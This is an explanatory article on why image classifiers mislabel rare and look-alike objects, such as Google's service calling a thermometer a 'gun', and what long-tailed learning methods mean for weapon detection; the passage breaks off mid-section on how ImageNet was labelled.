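# Why image classifiers misrecognise rare and look-alike objects, and what this means for weapon detection

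## How an image classifier picks a label

An image classifier is a computer program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list ("cat", "thermometer", "gun") and a score for every label on that list. Engineers collect pictures that people have already labelled, called the training data, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its labels mostly agree with the human ones. A detector does the same and also marks where the object is in the picture. Security companies sell both to find weapons in camera footage and X-ray images of baggage.

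Image classifiers are more likely to misrecognise objects that were rare in the training data, that resemble another class, or that someone has made to look like something else. In weapon detection, such a mistake either raises an alarm over a harmless object or lets a weapon pass as harmless.

### The thermometer that Google labelled a gun

In the spring of 2020 airports and train stations began checking travellers' temperatures, and the hand-held thermometer went from a specialist's instrument to a common sight. AlgorithmWatch's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results*, an article of April 2020, describes what happened when the organisation, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, ran pictures of one through Google Vision Cloud, a service that returns labels for any image. For a photograph of a dark-skinned person holding a thermometer, the service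 returned "gun". For a similar photograph of a light-skinned person it returned "electronic device". AlgorithmWatch then tried a picture of a dark-skinned hand with a thermometer, which also came back as "gun", and laid a salmon-coloured overlay on the hand. The label changed to "monocular". (A later article by AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, Kayser-Bril, in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, gives that label as "tool". The service returns several labels per picture, so both may have appeared.)

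By 6 April the "gun" label was gone. Tracy Frey, a director at Google, called the result unacceptable and apologised. She said that Google's investigation had found some objects mislabelled as firearms across a range of skin tones, but "no evidence of systemic bias related to skin tone", and that the company had adjusted the confidence scores. Agathe Balayn, a doctoral researcher at Delft University of Technology who works on bias in automated systems, tried several more images and thought that this might be "a case of inaccuracy without a statistical bias". She wrote that nobody could say the system was biased unless it was tested more rigorously.

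AlgorithmWatch describes only two pairs of images. The people in the first pair differ, and so may much else in the photographs. The second pair is a better experiment because only the colour of the hand changed. It shows that the answer depended on that colour for this one photograph, but not how often that happens, and a coloured overlay is not the same as light skin. "Monocular" was also wrong, and nobody disputes that the service could not recognise a thermometer. The separate claim that dark skin made "gun" a more likely wrong answer is plausible, but two pairs of images cannot settle it. Frey's statement does not settle it either, because objects can be labelled as firearms across all skin tones and still be labelled that way more often for some, and the passages that AlgorithmWatch quotes contain no counts.

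### From pixels to probabilities

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each made up of three whole numbers between 0 and 255 for red, green and blue. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), a lecture for Stanford's computer-vision course, gives the example of an 800 by 600 picture, which contains 1.44 million numbers. All of them change when the camera moves, even if the object stays still. This is why nobody has managed to write a rule for recognising a cat from pixel values.

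The simplest classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, with a separate set of weights for each label. The lecture's example is an image of four pixels, with values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the constant is 1.1, so the score for "cat" is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 + 1.1 = −96.8. The score for "dog" is 437.9, the highest, so the classifier picks "dog".

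A deep neural network does the same sum at its last step, but not on raw pixels. Many earlier layers first turn the picture into a list of features, numbers that respond to shapes, textures and arrangements which proved useful in training. In the notation of *Inspecting class hierarchies in classification-based metric learning models* (2023), the score for label $y$ is

$$l_y(x) = W_y^T f(x) + b_y$$

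where $f(x)$ is the list of features, $W_y$ the weights for that label and $b_y$ the constant. What an object is for enters this sum only so far as it affects how the object looks. A thermometer with a pistol grip will share a good many features with a pistol.

Raw scores can be any size, positive or negative. To turn them into something that behaves like probabilities, most classifiers apply the softmax function, which raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

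$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(l_c(x))}{\sum_{y} \exp(l_y(x))}$$

Li and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a cat that a badly fitted classifier scores 3.2 for "cat", 5.1 for "car" and −1.7 for "frog". To convert these scores to probabilities, the classifier takes their exponentials, 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and divides each by their sum. This gives 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00, so the classifier labels the photograph "car".

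Softmax depends only on the gaps between scores. Subtracting 10 from all three scores (giving −6.8, −4.9 and −11.7) leaves the probabilities unchanged at 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00, because the common factor cancels. The gap of about two points between the top two scores gives odds of nearly seven to one.

Training searches for weights that make the correct label probable. The usual measure of error, the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. For the cat it is −log 0.13 = 2.04, which is worse than the 1.10 that would result from giving all three labels equal probability. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows that the rate at which the loss changes with each score is the probability the classifier gave to that label, minus 1 if the label is correct. This is −0.87 for "cat" and +0.87 for "car". The training algorithm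 moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, so that the score for "cat" rises and the score for "car" falls, and repeats this over the whole training set many times.

The loss never reaches zero, because a probability of exactly 1 would need an infinite score. Training therefore keeps widening the gaps between scores, even for pictures that the classifier already labels correctly. Practitioners often call the probability the model's "confidence". Softmax ensures that the probabilities are positive and add up to one, but it does not guarantee that 87 of every hundred pictures given a probability of 0.87 for "car" contain a car, especially for kinds of picture that were missing from the training data.

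### Labels from text

Many newer systems no longer learn a separate set of weights for each label. CLIP, a family of models from OpenAI, learned to match pictures with captions, and its users supply the labels as text. *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the procedure. One network turns the picture into a point in a space of several hundred dimensions, and another turns each sentence ("a photo of a gun.") into a point in the same space. The score for each label is the similarity of the two points divided by a constant, typically 0.01, which magnifies small differences. The same softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If a picture had a similarity of 0.27 with "gun" and 0.25 with "thermometer", softmax over those two labels would give "gun" 88%.

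SigLIP, a later model, learned by judging separately whether each caption matched each picture. *BiCLIP* (2026) explains that users still typically apply softmax when they classify with it, so the answer is again relative to the names on the list. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) tested SigLIP 2 on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with a thousand classes, and found that it did better with rewritten class names than with the original ones. With the best set of names, putting "itap of" (internet shorthand for "I took a picture of") in front of each added almost 1% to accuracy. Whoever runs such a model can at least add "thermometer" to the list without retraining it.

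Google's service instead gives each label its own score between 0 and 1, which suits pictures where more than one label is true. Google Cloud's documentation shows a street scene with the labels street (0.87), snapshot (0.85), town (0.85), night (0.80) and alley (0.71). These scores add up to about 4.1, so they cannot be shares of a single softmax. "Gun" can therefore appear even when "thermometer" scores higher, as long as its own score is high enough.

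### The threshold and the two kinds of mistake

How high is high enough is a human decision. A weapon-detection system raises an alarm when the score for "weapon" passes a threshold that the vendor or the customer has set. Suppose that a system examines 1,000 items, 100 of them weapons, with these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless items | 45 | 855 | 900 |
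| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real weapons that the system flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real weapons, here 80 out of 125, or 64%. Recall and the false-alarm rate each use one row of the table, but precision combines both rows, so it also depends on prevalence, the share of items that are weapons. In most real settings, prevalence is far below the one in ten assumed here.

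Raising the threshold leads to fewer false alarms but more missed weapons. For example, false alarms might fall from 45 to 9, while the number of weapons found falls from 80 to 60. Precision then rises to 87% and recall drops to 60%, though the classifier is no better at telling weapons from anything else.

This appears to be what Google did about the thermometer. According to Kayser-Bril, the service now shows "gun" only when it recognises one with high certainty. That removes the wrong label, but it will also remove the label from some photographs of actual guns. Neither AlgorithmWatch article reports how many. Google took a more drastic step after Google Photos labelled two dark-skinned people "gorillas" in 2015. According to a Wired report cited by AlgorithmWatch, the company stopped returning the label altogether, even for pictures of gorillas, which in the table's terms reduces both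 the false-alarm rate and recall to zero.

The loss is tolerable in a photo library, but in weapon detection both false alarms and missed weapons cause harm. Deborah Raji, then at New York University's AI Now Institute, told AlgorithmWatch that schools, concert halls, apartment complexes and supermarkets in the United States were using weapon-recognition tools, and that most of these tools resembled Google's.

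### Rare weapons, look-alikes and disguised weapons

Three situations produce most of the trouble, and they call for different remedies.

A classifier tends to miss a rare weapon, such as an unusual type of gun, that a person who knows guns would recognise at once. It was trained on few or no pictures like it, and its weights for "gun" fit the common types. The unusual gun therefore tends to get a low score, and missing it lowers the system's recall.

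A look-alike is a harmless object that resembles a weapon in shape, size or the way people hold it. The thermometer is a look-alike, and so was the bag of chips that set off a gun alarm at an American school in 2025. When a classifier gives a look-alike too high a score for "gun", it causes a false alarm, which lowers precision.

A disguised weapon looks like some other object. Classifiers usually miss it, as they do a rare form of weapon, but for a different reason. Its visible features strongly match a harmless label, and a person looking at the same photograph would probably choose that label too. More training pictures may teach a model to recognise an unusual gun, but they cannot supply information that the photograph does not contain, so detecting disguised weapons depends heavily on whether the sensor records more than the outer surface.

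Changing the threshold cannot fix a classifier that scores a harmless object above a weapon. If a rare pistol scores 0.4 and a thermometer scores 0.7, any threshold low enough to catch the pistol also flags the thermometer. Correcting the order requires a change to the classifier or a different sensor. Lowering the threshold helps even less with a disguised weapon, whose score may be close to zero.

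### Why systematic errors are worse than noise

All of these errors are systematic, meaning they recur whenever the same kind of object appears. Random errors come from chance conditions such as blur, a passing shadow or an awkward angle, so they affect one picture of an object but not the next.

Two systems can have the same overall recall, say 80%, but miss weapons in different ways. The first has a 20% chance of missing any weapon on each look, independently of other looks. The second always finds four kinds of weapon and never finds a fifth kind, which makes up a fifth of the total. If both get a second look at every item, the first system's recall rises to 96%, because it now misses a weapon only if it fails both times (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). The second system's recall stays at 80% however many looks it gets. Adding cameras or video frames therefore helps the first system but not the second.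 Real systems fall somewhere in between.

A tester can deliberately look for systematic errors. For example, they could photograph fifty thermometers in hands of many skin tones, against the same few backgrounds, and count the labels to learn whether a classifier tends to mislabel thermometers and whether skin colour makes the problem worse. This is roughly the rigorous testing that Balayn found missing in 2020.

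### Four explanations

Researchers have offered four explanations for these errors, and more than one may apply to the same object. The first is a shortage of pictures for classes in the long tail, the many classes that each have few examples in a dataset. AlgorithmWatch gave this shortage as the reason computer-vision systems could not label the thermometer. The second is that a dataset's categories may group unlike things together or its labels may be wrong, and Kayser-Bril lists bad tagging among the possible causes of Google's errors. The third is that classifiers rely on cues that work only in the training data, such as the snowy background that, in AlgorithmWatch's example, led a classifier to label dogs as wolves. This explanation comes from research on distribution shift, the difference between the training images and those a model processes in use. The fourth comes from research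 on open-set recognition, the study of inputs that belong to none of the listed classes, and is that a classifier that must choose from the list cannot answer "none of these".

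## First explanation: too few training examples

People photograph phones often and antique pistols rarely, so a dataset built from available pictures has a few large classes and many small ones. Researchers on long-tailed recognition, the branch of computer vision that studies such datasets, argue that this hurts rare classes in two ways. First, the model sees few pictures of a rare class, so it learns little about how the object looks. Second, training biases the model against rare labels, even when it has learned what the objects look like. A short formula largely corrects the second problem, but the first is much harder to fix.

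A common test is ImageNet-LT, a version of the ImageNet benchmark from which researchers deleted pictures until the largest of its thousand classes had 1,280 and the smallest had five. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, trained an ordinary classifier on it and tested it on equal numbers of pictures from every class. The classifier got 65.9% of the test pictures right in classes with more than 100 training pictures, but only 7.7% in classes with fewer than 20. Because the small classes were created by deleting pictures, they were probably not much harder to recognise in the first place.

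### Why training favours common classes

Suppose 1% of the training pictures show guns and 99% show phones. A program that ignores the picture and always answers "phone" is wrong only 1% of the time. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) therefore measures success by the balanced error, the average of the error rates of the separate classes. This program gets every phone right and every gun wrong, so its balanced error is 50%, no better than a coin toss.

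Real training is less extreme, but it biases the model in the same direction. Each training picture raises the score of its own label and lowers the scores of the others, so the score for "gun" is lowered 99 times for every time it is raised. These changes balance only when the model's average probability for "gun" across the training set has fallen to about 1%. This is correct behaviour if the model's task is to be right as often as possible on pictures like those in the training set, but it becomes a problem when the rare class deserves more weight than its share of the pictures.

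### Logit adjustment

"Logit" is another name for the raw score that goes into the softmax. The method of Menon and colleagues starts from Bayes' rule:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)\,P(y)}{P(x)}$$

Here $P(x \mid y)$ is how likely the picture $x$ is among pictures of class $y$, and $P(y)$ is the share of that class in the training data. A model trained with the usual loss tries to estimate the left-hand side. Taking logarithms gives its score for each label:

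$$s_y(x) = \log P(x \mid y) + \log P(y) + \text{constant}$$

The constant is the same for every label, so it does not affect the softmax. The second term causes the problem, because it depends only on how many pictures of the class the engineers collected. Subtracting it leaves $\log P(x \mid y)$, and the classifier then picks the class under which the picture is most likely. This rule minimises the balanced error, because the balanced error is what the ordinary error rate would be if all classes were equally common. $P(y)$ would then be the same for every label and would not affect the choice.

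Suppose a picture is ten times more likely among guns than among phones. The trained model multiplies these odds of 10 to 1 by the training data's odds of 1 to 99, which gives 10 to 99. It therefore gives "gun" a probability of 10/109, or about 9%, and classifies the picture as a phone. In scores, the picture adds 2.3 points in favour of "gun" and the class sizes subtract 4.6. Adjustment removes the 4.6-point penalty, so the odds return to 10 to 1 and the probability of "gun" rises to about 91%.

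The unadjusted classifier calculated correctly. Among 109 such pictures, drawn in the same proportions as the training data, 10 would show guns and 99 would show phones. The unadjusted classifier labels them all as phones and misses the ten guns, while the adjusted one labels them all as guns, finding all ten but raising 99 false alarms. With only two labels, the adjustment is equivalent to lowering the original classifier's threshold for answering "gun" from a probability of 50% to 1%. Using the balanced error therefore means treating a missed gun as being as bad as 99 false alarms, a judgement that may be reasonable for weapons.

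The procedure gives the model no information about what guns look like. Like any change of threshold, it cannot separate a rare pistol from a thermometer that scores higher.

The correction can also reduce false alarms, since it shifts predictions towards rarer labels. Suppose a training set had twenty gun pictures for every thermometer picture, and a photograph's features were five times as common in thermometer pictures as in gun pictures. The unadjusted model would give "gun" a probability of 80%, and the adjusted one would give "thermometer" 83%. If a shortage of thermometer pictures caused the error in Google's service, part of that error may have come from the model's bias towards the more common label.

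Engineers can subtract the logarithms after training or build the offset into the training loss. Menon and colleagues found that building it into the loss worked slightly better in most of their tests. This version cut the balanced error from 53.1% to 48.9% on ImageNet-LT and from 38.7% to 33.6% on iNaturalist, a naturally long-tailed collection of wildlife photographs. Most of the improvement was in the rare classes.

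The derivation assumes that the model's outputs are the probabilities $P(y \mid x)$, which *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) calls the calibration assumption. Neural networks often violate it. Menon and colleagues deal with this by multiplying the subtracted term by an adjustable factor. On a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, subtraction after training reduced the balanced error from 27.2% to 22.6%, and to 19.1% with the best possible factor. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) instead estimates the preference for each class that the model has learned, which may differ from the class's share of the pictures. This correction improved accuracy in all twelve comparisons that the paper lists for ImageNet-LT and iNaturalist, but by only 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points.

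### Re-weighting and wider margins

An older remedy multiplies the loss on each picture by a weight that is larger for smaller classes. With weights inversely proportional to class size, a mistake on a gun would count 99 times as much as a mistake on a phone. *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2019) shows most clearly on text that re-weighting can reduce errors on a small class while increasing them on a large one. The researchers deleted 90% of the negative film reviews from a training set of positive and negative ones, then trained a classifier on the rest. Re-weighting reduced its error on negative reviews from 70.8% to 42.1% and raised its error on positive reviews from 2.9% to 5.2%.

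Re-weighting gave worse results when there were many classes. Cao and colleagues tried a gentler form, which replaces the number of pictures in a class, $n$, with an "effective number", $(1-\beta^n)/(1-\beta)$, where $\beta$ is a constant below 1. The effective number grows more and more slowly as $n$ rises, on the assumption that the thousandth picture of a phone adds less than the tenth. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, this raised the overall error from 61.7% to 66.0% when the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest. When half the classes shared one large size and the other half shared one small size, the error rose from 61.5% to 78.7%.

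Very large weights on a few pictures make training unstable. Menon and colleagues describe a simpler problem. A large network can fit its whole training set, and once the loss on a gun picture is close to zero, multiplying it by 99 still leaves it close to zero.

Cao and colleagues' own method asks for more than a correct answer on the training pictures. The margin of a picture is the score of its correct label minus the highest score among the wrong ones. A classifier with a wide margin on its training pictures has room for new pictures that look a little different, and a rare class needs more room because its few pictures show less of how the class varies. A theoretical bound on the error for class $j$, with $n_j$ pictures and smallest margin $\gamma_j$, contains the term

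$$\frac{1}{\gamma_j\sqrt{n_j}}$$

With two classes, moving the boundary widens one class's margin and narrows the other's by the same amount, so the sum of the two margins stays fixed. The sum of the two error terms is then smallest when each margin is proportional to $n_j^{-1/4}$. A class with a hundredth as many pictures as the other should therefore get a margin about 3.2 times as wide.

They combined this with deferred re-weighting, which applies the weights only in the last stage of training. On iNaturalist, the error was 42.9% with ordinary training, 35.4% with margins alone, 36.3% with deferred re-weighting alone, and 32.0% with both. Accuracy was still far higher for common classes than for rare ones. *A Simple Long-Tailed Recognition Baseline via Vision-Language Model* (Ma, Geng and colleagues, 2021) lists the combined method's accuracy on long-tailed CIFAR-100 as 61.5% for classes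 with many pictures and 20.2% for classes with few.

These gains are somewhat uncertain. Kang and colleagues reported that they could not reproduce Cao and colleagues' iNaturalist figures. They also found that running ordinary training for 200 passes instead of 90 raised accuracy on the same data from 61.7% to 65.8%. A remedy can therefore look better than it is when compared with a baseline that was trained too briefly.

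Menon and colleagues also object to Cao's margin on theoretical grounds. It depends only on the size of the correct class, whereas logit adjustment sets a separate margin for each pair of labels. That margin is wide for a gun against the label "phone" and zero for two equally rare classes. Only logit adjustment is guaranteed to reach the lowest balanced error given unlimited data. In experiments, adding Cao's margin to logit adjustment reduced the error on iNaturalist from 33.6% to 31.6% but raised it on ImageNet-LT from 48.9% to 51.3%.

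### Retraining only the last layer

Kang and colleagues asked whether the imbalance damages the layers that produce the features or the last layer, which scores the labels. They trained a whole network in the ordinary way, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer from scratch with class-balanced sampling, which draws every class equally often. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-LT, in per cent, by the number of training pictures in the class.

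| Training | Over 100 | 20 to 100 | Under 20 | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| Class-balanced sampling throughout | 61.8 | 40.1 | 15.5 | 45.1 |
| Ordinary, then whole network retrained | 55.4 | 45.3 | 24.5 | 46.3 |
| Ordinary, then last layer retrained | 61.5 | 46.2 | 27.0 | 49.5 |

Retraining the last layer raised accuracy by 19.3 points on the rarest classes and lowered it by 4.4 points on the common ones. On Places-LT, a similar collection of scenes, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 24.9% on the rare classes and fell from 45.7% to 42.0% on the common ones. Balancing the data from the start helped the rare classes less, and retraining the whole network hurt the common ones more. Kang and colleagues conclude that imbalance may do little damage to the features, and that most of the error that can be fixed comes from how the last layer uses them.

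This fits the arithmetic of logit adjustment, because the preference for common labels can most easily build up in the last layer. But the repair is only a partial solution, since the network still got 73% of the test pictures in the rarest classes wrong afterwards.

Combining methods that correct for class imbalance can overcorrect. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tested combinations on long-tailed CIFAR-100. With logit adjustment alone, its method was 62.4% accurate on common classes and 26.1% on rare ones. Adding class-balanced sampling, which corrects for the same imbalance, raised accuracy on rare classes to 31.4% but lowered it on common classes to 48.7%. Overall accuracy fell from 47.2% to 45.0%.

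### Why a learner has to memorise single pictures

Counting pictures by class misses part of the long tail. A class such as "gun" contains subgroups that have no label of their own, and some of these may have only one picture in the whole dataset. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a learner cannot do well on such data unless it memorises individual pictures.

A dataset of 50,000 pictures may contain one gun of a type that appears nowhere else in it and that resembles the other guns too little for a model to predict its label from them. If the type makes up about one in 50,000 of all pictures, more examples will probably turn up in use, and memorising this one will help the model recognise them. But the picture may also be an outlier whose type will never appear again, and one example isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. A model that ignores all such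 pictures will miss the rare types that do recur, and in a long-tailed dataset these add up to a substantial share of the pictures it will have to classify. It therefore does better to memorise them all, even though this includes outliers and some wrongly labelled pictures.

Feldman calculates the added error for one standard long-tailed distribution, Zipf's, in which the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 pictures, about 17% of the pictures are the only example of their subgroup. For a problem with ten classes, the best achievable error is around 15%, and a learner that fails to fit these single examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

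"Memorise" has an exact meaning here. The memorisation of a training picture $x_i$ with label $y_i$ is

$$P[\text{trained with it: } h(x_i)=y_i] - P[\text{trained without it: } h(x_i)=y_i]$$

where $h$ is the trained model. If the model labels the picture correctly only when that very picture was in the training set, the value is close to 1.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real pictures. They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the models trained with a given picture to those trained without it. They used this method because deleting one picture at a time and retraining would have taken millions of runs. About 32% of ImageNet's training pictures had a memorisation value of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for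 removing the same number at random.

That difference is small. Feldman and Zhang found more telling evidence in pairs of pictures, where one memorised training picture raised the chance of a correct answer on one particular test picture by at least 15 percentage points. CIFAR-100 had 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 test pictures. When Feldman and Zhang removed the training pictures in these pairs and trained again, accuracy on the 888 test pictures fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, with almost no loss on the other test pictures. For 774 of the 888, only one training picture had an influence that large, as the theory predicts.

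CIFAR-100 contains many near-duplicates, and pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or shots from the same series. It is unsurprising that a model benefits from having seen nearly the same photograph. However, more than 80% of the influences were below that level, and most of those pairs showed similar objects in unrelated photographs. On ImageNet, which has fewer near-duplicates and shots from the same series, the pairs covered only 2.9% of the test pictures. Later theorists have reached the same conclusion using other mathematical methods, but the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far these results extend to typical datasets.

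Feldman and Zhang also found that most of the memorising happens in the layers before the last one. When they retrained only the last layer, on features from a network already trained on every picture, 38 training pictures had a memorisation value above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks. The earlier layers had already moved the odd pictures close to others of their class. Retraining the last layer can therefore make better use of the information about a rare object that is already in the features, but it can add little new information.

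For weapon detection, this means that one picture of an unusual pistol may improve a detector more than another thousand pictures of a common one. It also means that limiting memorisation, for example by compressing a model or training it under strict privacy guarantees, reduces accuracy most on rare subgroups. Correcting for class size cannot give these subgroups extra weight, because an unusual pistol is labelled "gun" and weighted the same as every other gun.

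*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's argument and suggests that memorising may have a further benefit, because a model can combine rare features it has memorised to handle combinations missing from its training data.

### Starting from a large pretrained model

Few engineers now train a classifier from nothing. They start from a large model such as CLIP, which learned from 400 million pictures with captions, and fine-tune it, meaning that they train it further on their own data. Ma and colleagues first tested CLIP on ImageNet-LT with no further training, then trained it on the long-tailed data without balancing, and then repeated this with balanced sampling in a short last step, which adjusted only a small added layer. These are the accuracies, again in per cent by class size:

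| Version of CLIP | Over 100 | 20 to 100 | Under 20 | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 59.4 | 57.5 | 57.6 | 58.2 |
| Trained without balancing | 77.3 | 57.4 | 39.0 | 62.6 |
| Balanced last step | 71.0 | 66.3 | 59.5 | 67.2 |

Before fine-tuning, CLIP performed almost equally well on common and rare classes. Ordinary fine-tuning on long-tailed data brought back the bias toward common classes, and a balanced final step removed most of it. The old remedy of balancing still worked, but much of its effect was to undo damage from fine-tuning. On the rarest classes, the final model was only 1.9 points better than the original CLIP.

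Later work has mostly tried to make fine-tuning less damaging. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) found that heavy fine-tuning hurts, and proposed LIFT, a method that freezes most of the network and trains a small number of parameters. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) still uses LIFT as a standard of comparison, and describes the harm from heavy fine-tuning as distorted features and a loss of general knowledge.

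*CUE* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on long-tailed data often makes a model confuse related classes more than before, which is a problem for recognising look-alikes. The paper attributes this to giving each picture only one label, which treats every related label as wrong and so suppresses the features that the classes share. Its remedy is to add related labels, suggested by a vision-language model and a language model, to the training signal.

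Logit adjustment has lasted best of the older remedies. LIFT trains with it, and *CUE* builds it into its own loss. However, *Semantic-guided Fine-tuning of Foundation Model for Long-tailed Visual Recognition* (2025) still calls choosing its margins a significant challenge. Light fine-tuning also follows the main lesson of Kang and colleagues, which is to leave good features alone and correct the last step.

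*Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) doubts that the CLIP results show progress on rare classes. A class with five pictures in ImageNet-LT may have appeared thousands of times in CLIP's own training data, so the model may never have been short of examples. The even scores of the untouched CLIP support this. Pretraining is still just as useful to somebody who needs to recognise one of those classes today, but a good score on ImageNet-LT is weak evidence that a model can recognise objects that are rare on the web too, which could well include uncommon weapons.

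### The same few pictures

None of these remedies adds new pictures. If the smallest class in ImageNet-LT has five photographs and the largest has 1,280, class-balanced sampling shows the model each of the five 256 times as often as each photograph in the largest class. The model learns those five photographs very well, but if they all show the object from the left, they give it no information about how the object looks from the right.

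The same limit appears in the mathematics of the remedies. Logit adjustment assumes that $P(x \mid y)$, the distribution of pictures within a class, is the same in training and in use. The LIFT paper points out that a handful of pictures cannot guarantee this. In Cao and colleagues' theory, the bound on a class's error has a second term, $\log n/\sqrt{n_j}$, where $n$ is the size of the whole dataset and $n_j$ is the number of examples in the class. This term does not depend on the margin, so only more examples of the class can make it smaller.

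Engineers can address the shortage by making more examples or searching for them. *Feature Generation for Long-tail Classification* (2021) trains the network's feature layers in the usual way, then generates artificial features for the rare classes and uses them, instead of repeated real ones, to train the last layer. Other researchers transfer variation from common classes to rare ones. For example, they use the way a phone's appearance changes with angle and lighting to estimate how a rarer object's appearance would change. Engineers can also use an image generator to make whole pictures, as baggage-screening researchers do with X-ray images, or search the web for more real photographs.

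This only partly answers the objection. Variation borrowed from a common class helps when the rare object's appearance changes in the same way, as it does for most solid objects when they are rotated or the light dims. It cannot supply a shape that is missing from both classes. An image generator can, but only if its own training data included the object, and the classifier then learns from the generator's mistakes as if they were correct examples. Retrieved photographs avoid that problem, if they exist and the search finds the right ones.

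The reply is strong for a harmless look-alike such as the thermometer, because thermometers are cheap and legal, and a developer can photograph hundreds of them in different hands within a day. It is much weaker for a type of weapon that hardly anybody has photographed, because the generator and the search engine, like the classifier, have few pictures of it.

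## Second explanation: broad categories and wrong labels

A new photograph of a rare weapon helps a classifier only if somebody labels it correctly and its category makes sense. Researchers who audit datasets by rechecking the labels on pictures have found many problems with both. Training cannot fix these problems, because the loss only measures agreement with the label. If people labelled a harmless object "gun" in the training data, a classifier that learns to give it the same label has a low loss but is still wrong.

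### Four training sets for a pistol classifier

In *Automatic Handgun Detection Alarm in Videos Using Deep Learning*, Olmos, Tabik and Herrera (2017) applied this to weapons. They took a network already trained on ImageNet, fine-tuned it on four different sets of pictures, and tested each version on 304 photographs with a pistol and 304 without.

The first training set had two classes. "Gun" included pistols, rifles, machine guns, grenades, rocket launchers and tanks, and the other class contained various objects. The pictures came from online gun catalogues, tutorials and advertisements. For the second set, the researchers narrowed "gun" to "pistol", and the pictures labelled harmless included look-alikes, such as hands holding a mobile phone or a pen. The third set divided the harmless pictures into 27 classes and the fourth into 101, including ants, chairs and mobile phones.

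| Training set | Gun or pistol pictures | Pistols found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All guns, 2 classes | 3,990 | 32 | 191 | 14.3% | 10.5% |
| Pistols, 2 classes | 751 | 98 | 11 | 89.9% | 32.2% |
| Pistols, 28 classes | 751 | 85 | 5 | 94.4% | 28.0% |
| Pistols, 102 classes | 200 | 97 | 6 | 94.2% | 31.9% |

(The percentages here come from the counts, because the paper's own figures for the first set appear to have slipped one column to the right. The harmless pictures in that row also add up to 300, not 304.)

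The second version found three times as many pistols as the first and raised 11 false alarms instead of 191. Olmos and colleagues say the first version did worse because its "gun" class was too varied to learn. That is plausible, since one set of weights had to fit both tanks and pistols. But the second training set also had new harmless pictures of hands with phones and pens. The researchers did not train a version with the narrow class and the old harmless pictures, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from redefining "gun" and how much from the new pictures.

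The first version of the classifier flagged 64% of the harmless pictures but only 11% of the pistols, which is worse than a coin toss, since that would flag both equally often. A broad category doesn't explain this result, because it might leave the classifier unsure but wouldn't make it worse than chance. The background may be part of the reason. The researchers found that in most of the second version's false alarms, the model had mistaken a white background for part of the pistol, because most of the training pictures had one. If the first version had also learned from catalogue photographs to associate plain backgrounds with guns, it would tend to miss pistols in ordinary scenes and flag harmless objects photographed against white.

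Dividing the harmless pictures into many classes may have helped a little. "Everything else" has no typical look, but a class for mobile phones gives the classifier a label that can score highly when a phone appears, and softmax then lowers the probability of "pistol". False alarms fell from 11 to 5 or 6, though numbers this small could differ by chance. All three pistol-only versions still missed about two-thirds of the pistols or more. (A fifth version, a detector trained on 3,000 pictures of pistols in varied scenes, found all 304 but raised 57 false alarms.)

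Pérez-Hernández and colleagues took the idea of labelled look-alikes further. They studied phones, purses, banknotes and cards, which people hold much as they hold a weapon. Their method replaces the single choice among all labels with several two-way classifiers. In the one-versus-one scheme, each classifier separates one pair, such as handgun and phone, and the answers count as votes. In one-versus-all, each separates one kind of object from all the others. For handguns, knives and the four look-alikes, the first scheme needs 15 classifiers and the second needs six. In *MULTICAST* (2021), Olmos, Pérez-Hernández and colleagues report that such schemes improved the detection of handguns and knives overall but needed too much computation for live video. Pérez-Hernández worked on both papers, so this assessment is not independent.

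### How ImageNet got its labels

Faulty categories and labels occur in large image datasets as well as in small collections of gun pictures. The best evidence comes from ImageNet, because many researchers have checked it.

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how ImageNet's pictures were labelled. ImageNet's creators took their classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. They typed the names of each class into several search engines and gave every picture that came back that class as its proposed label. Crowd workers then saw a grid of these pictures with a description of the class, and ticked each one that contained an object of that class. Pictures with enough ticks went into the dataset.

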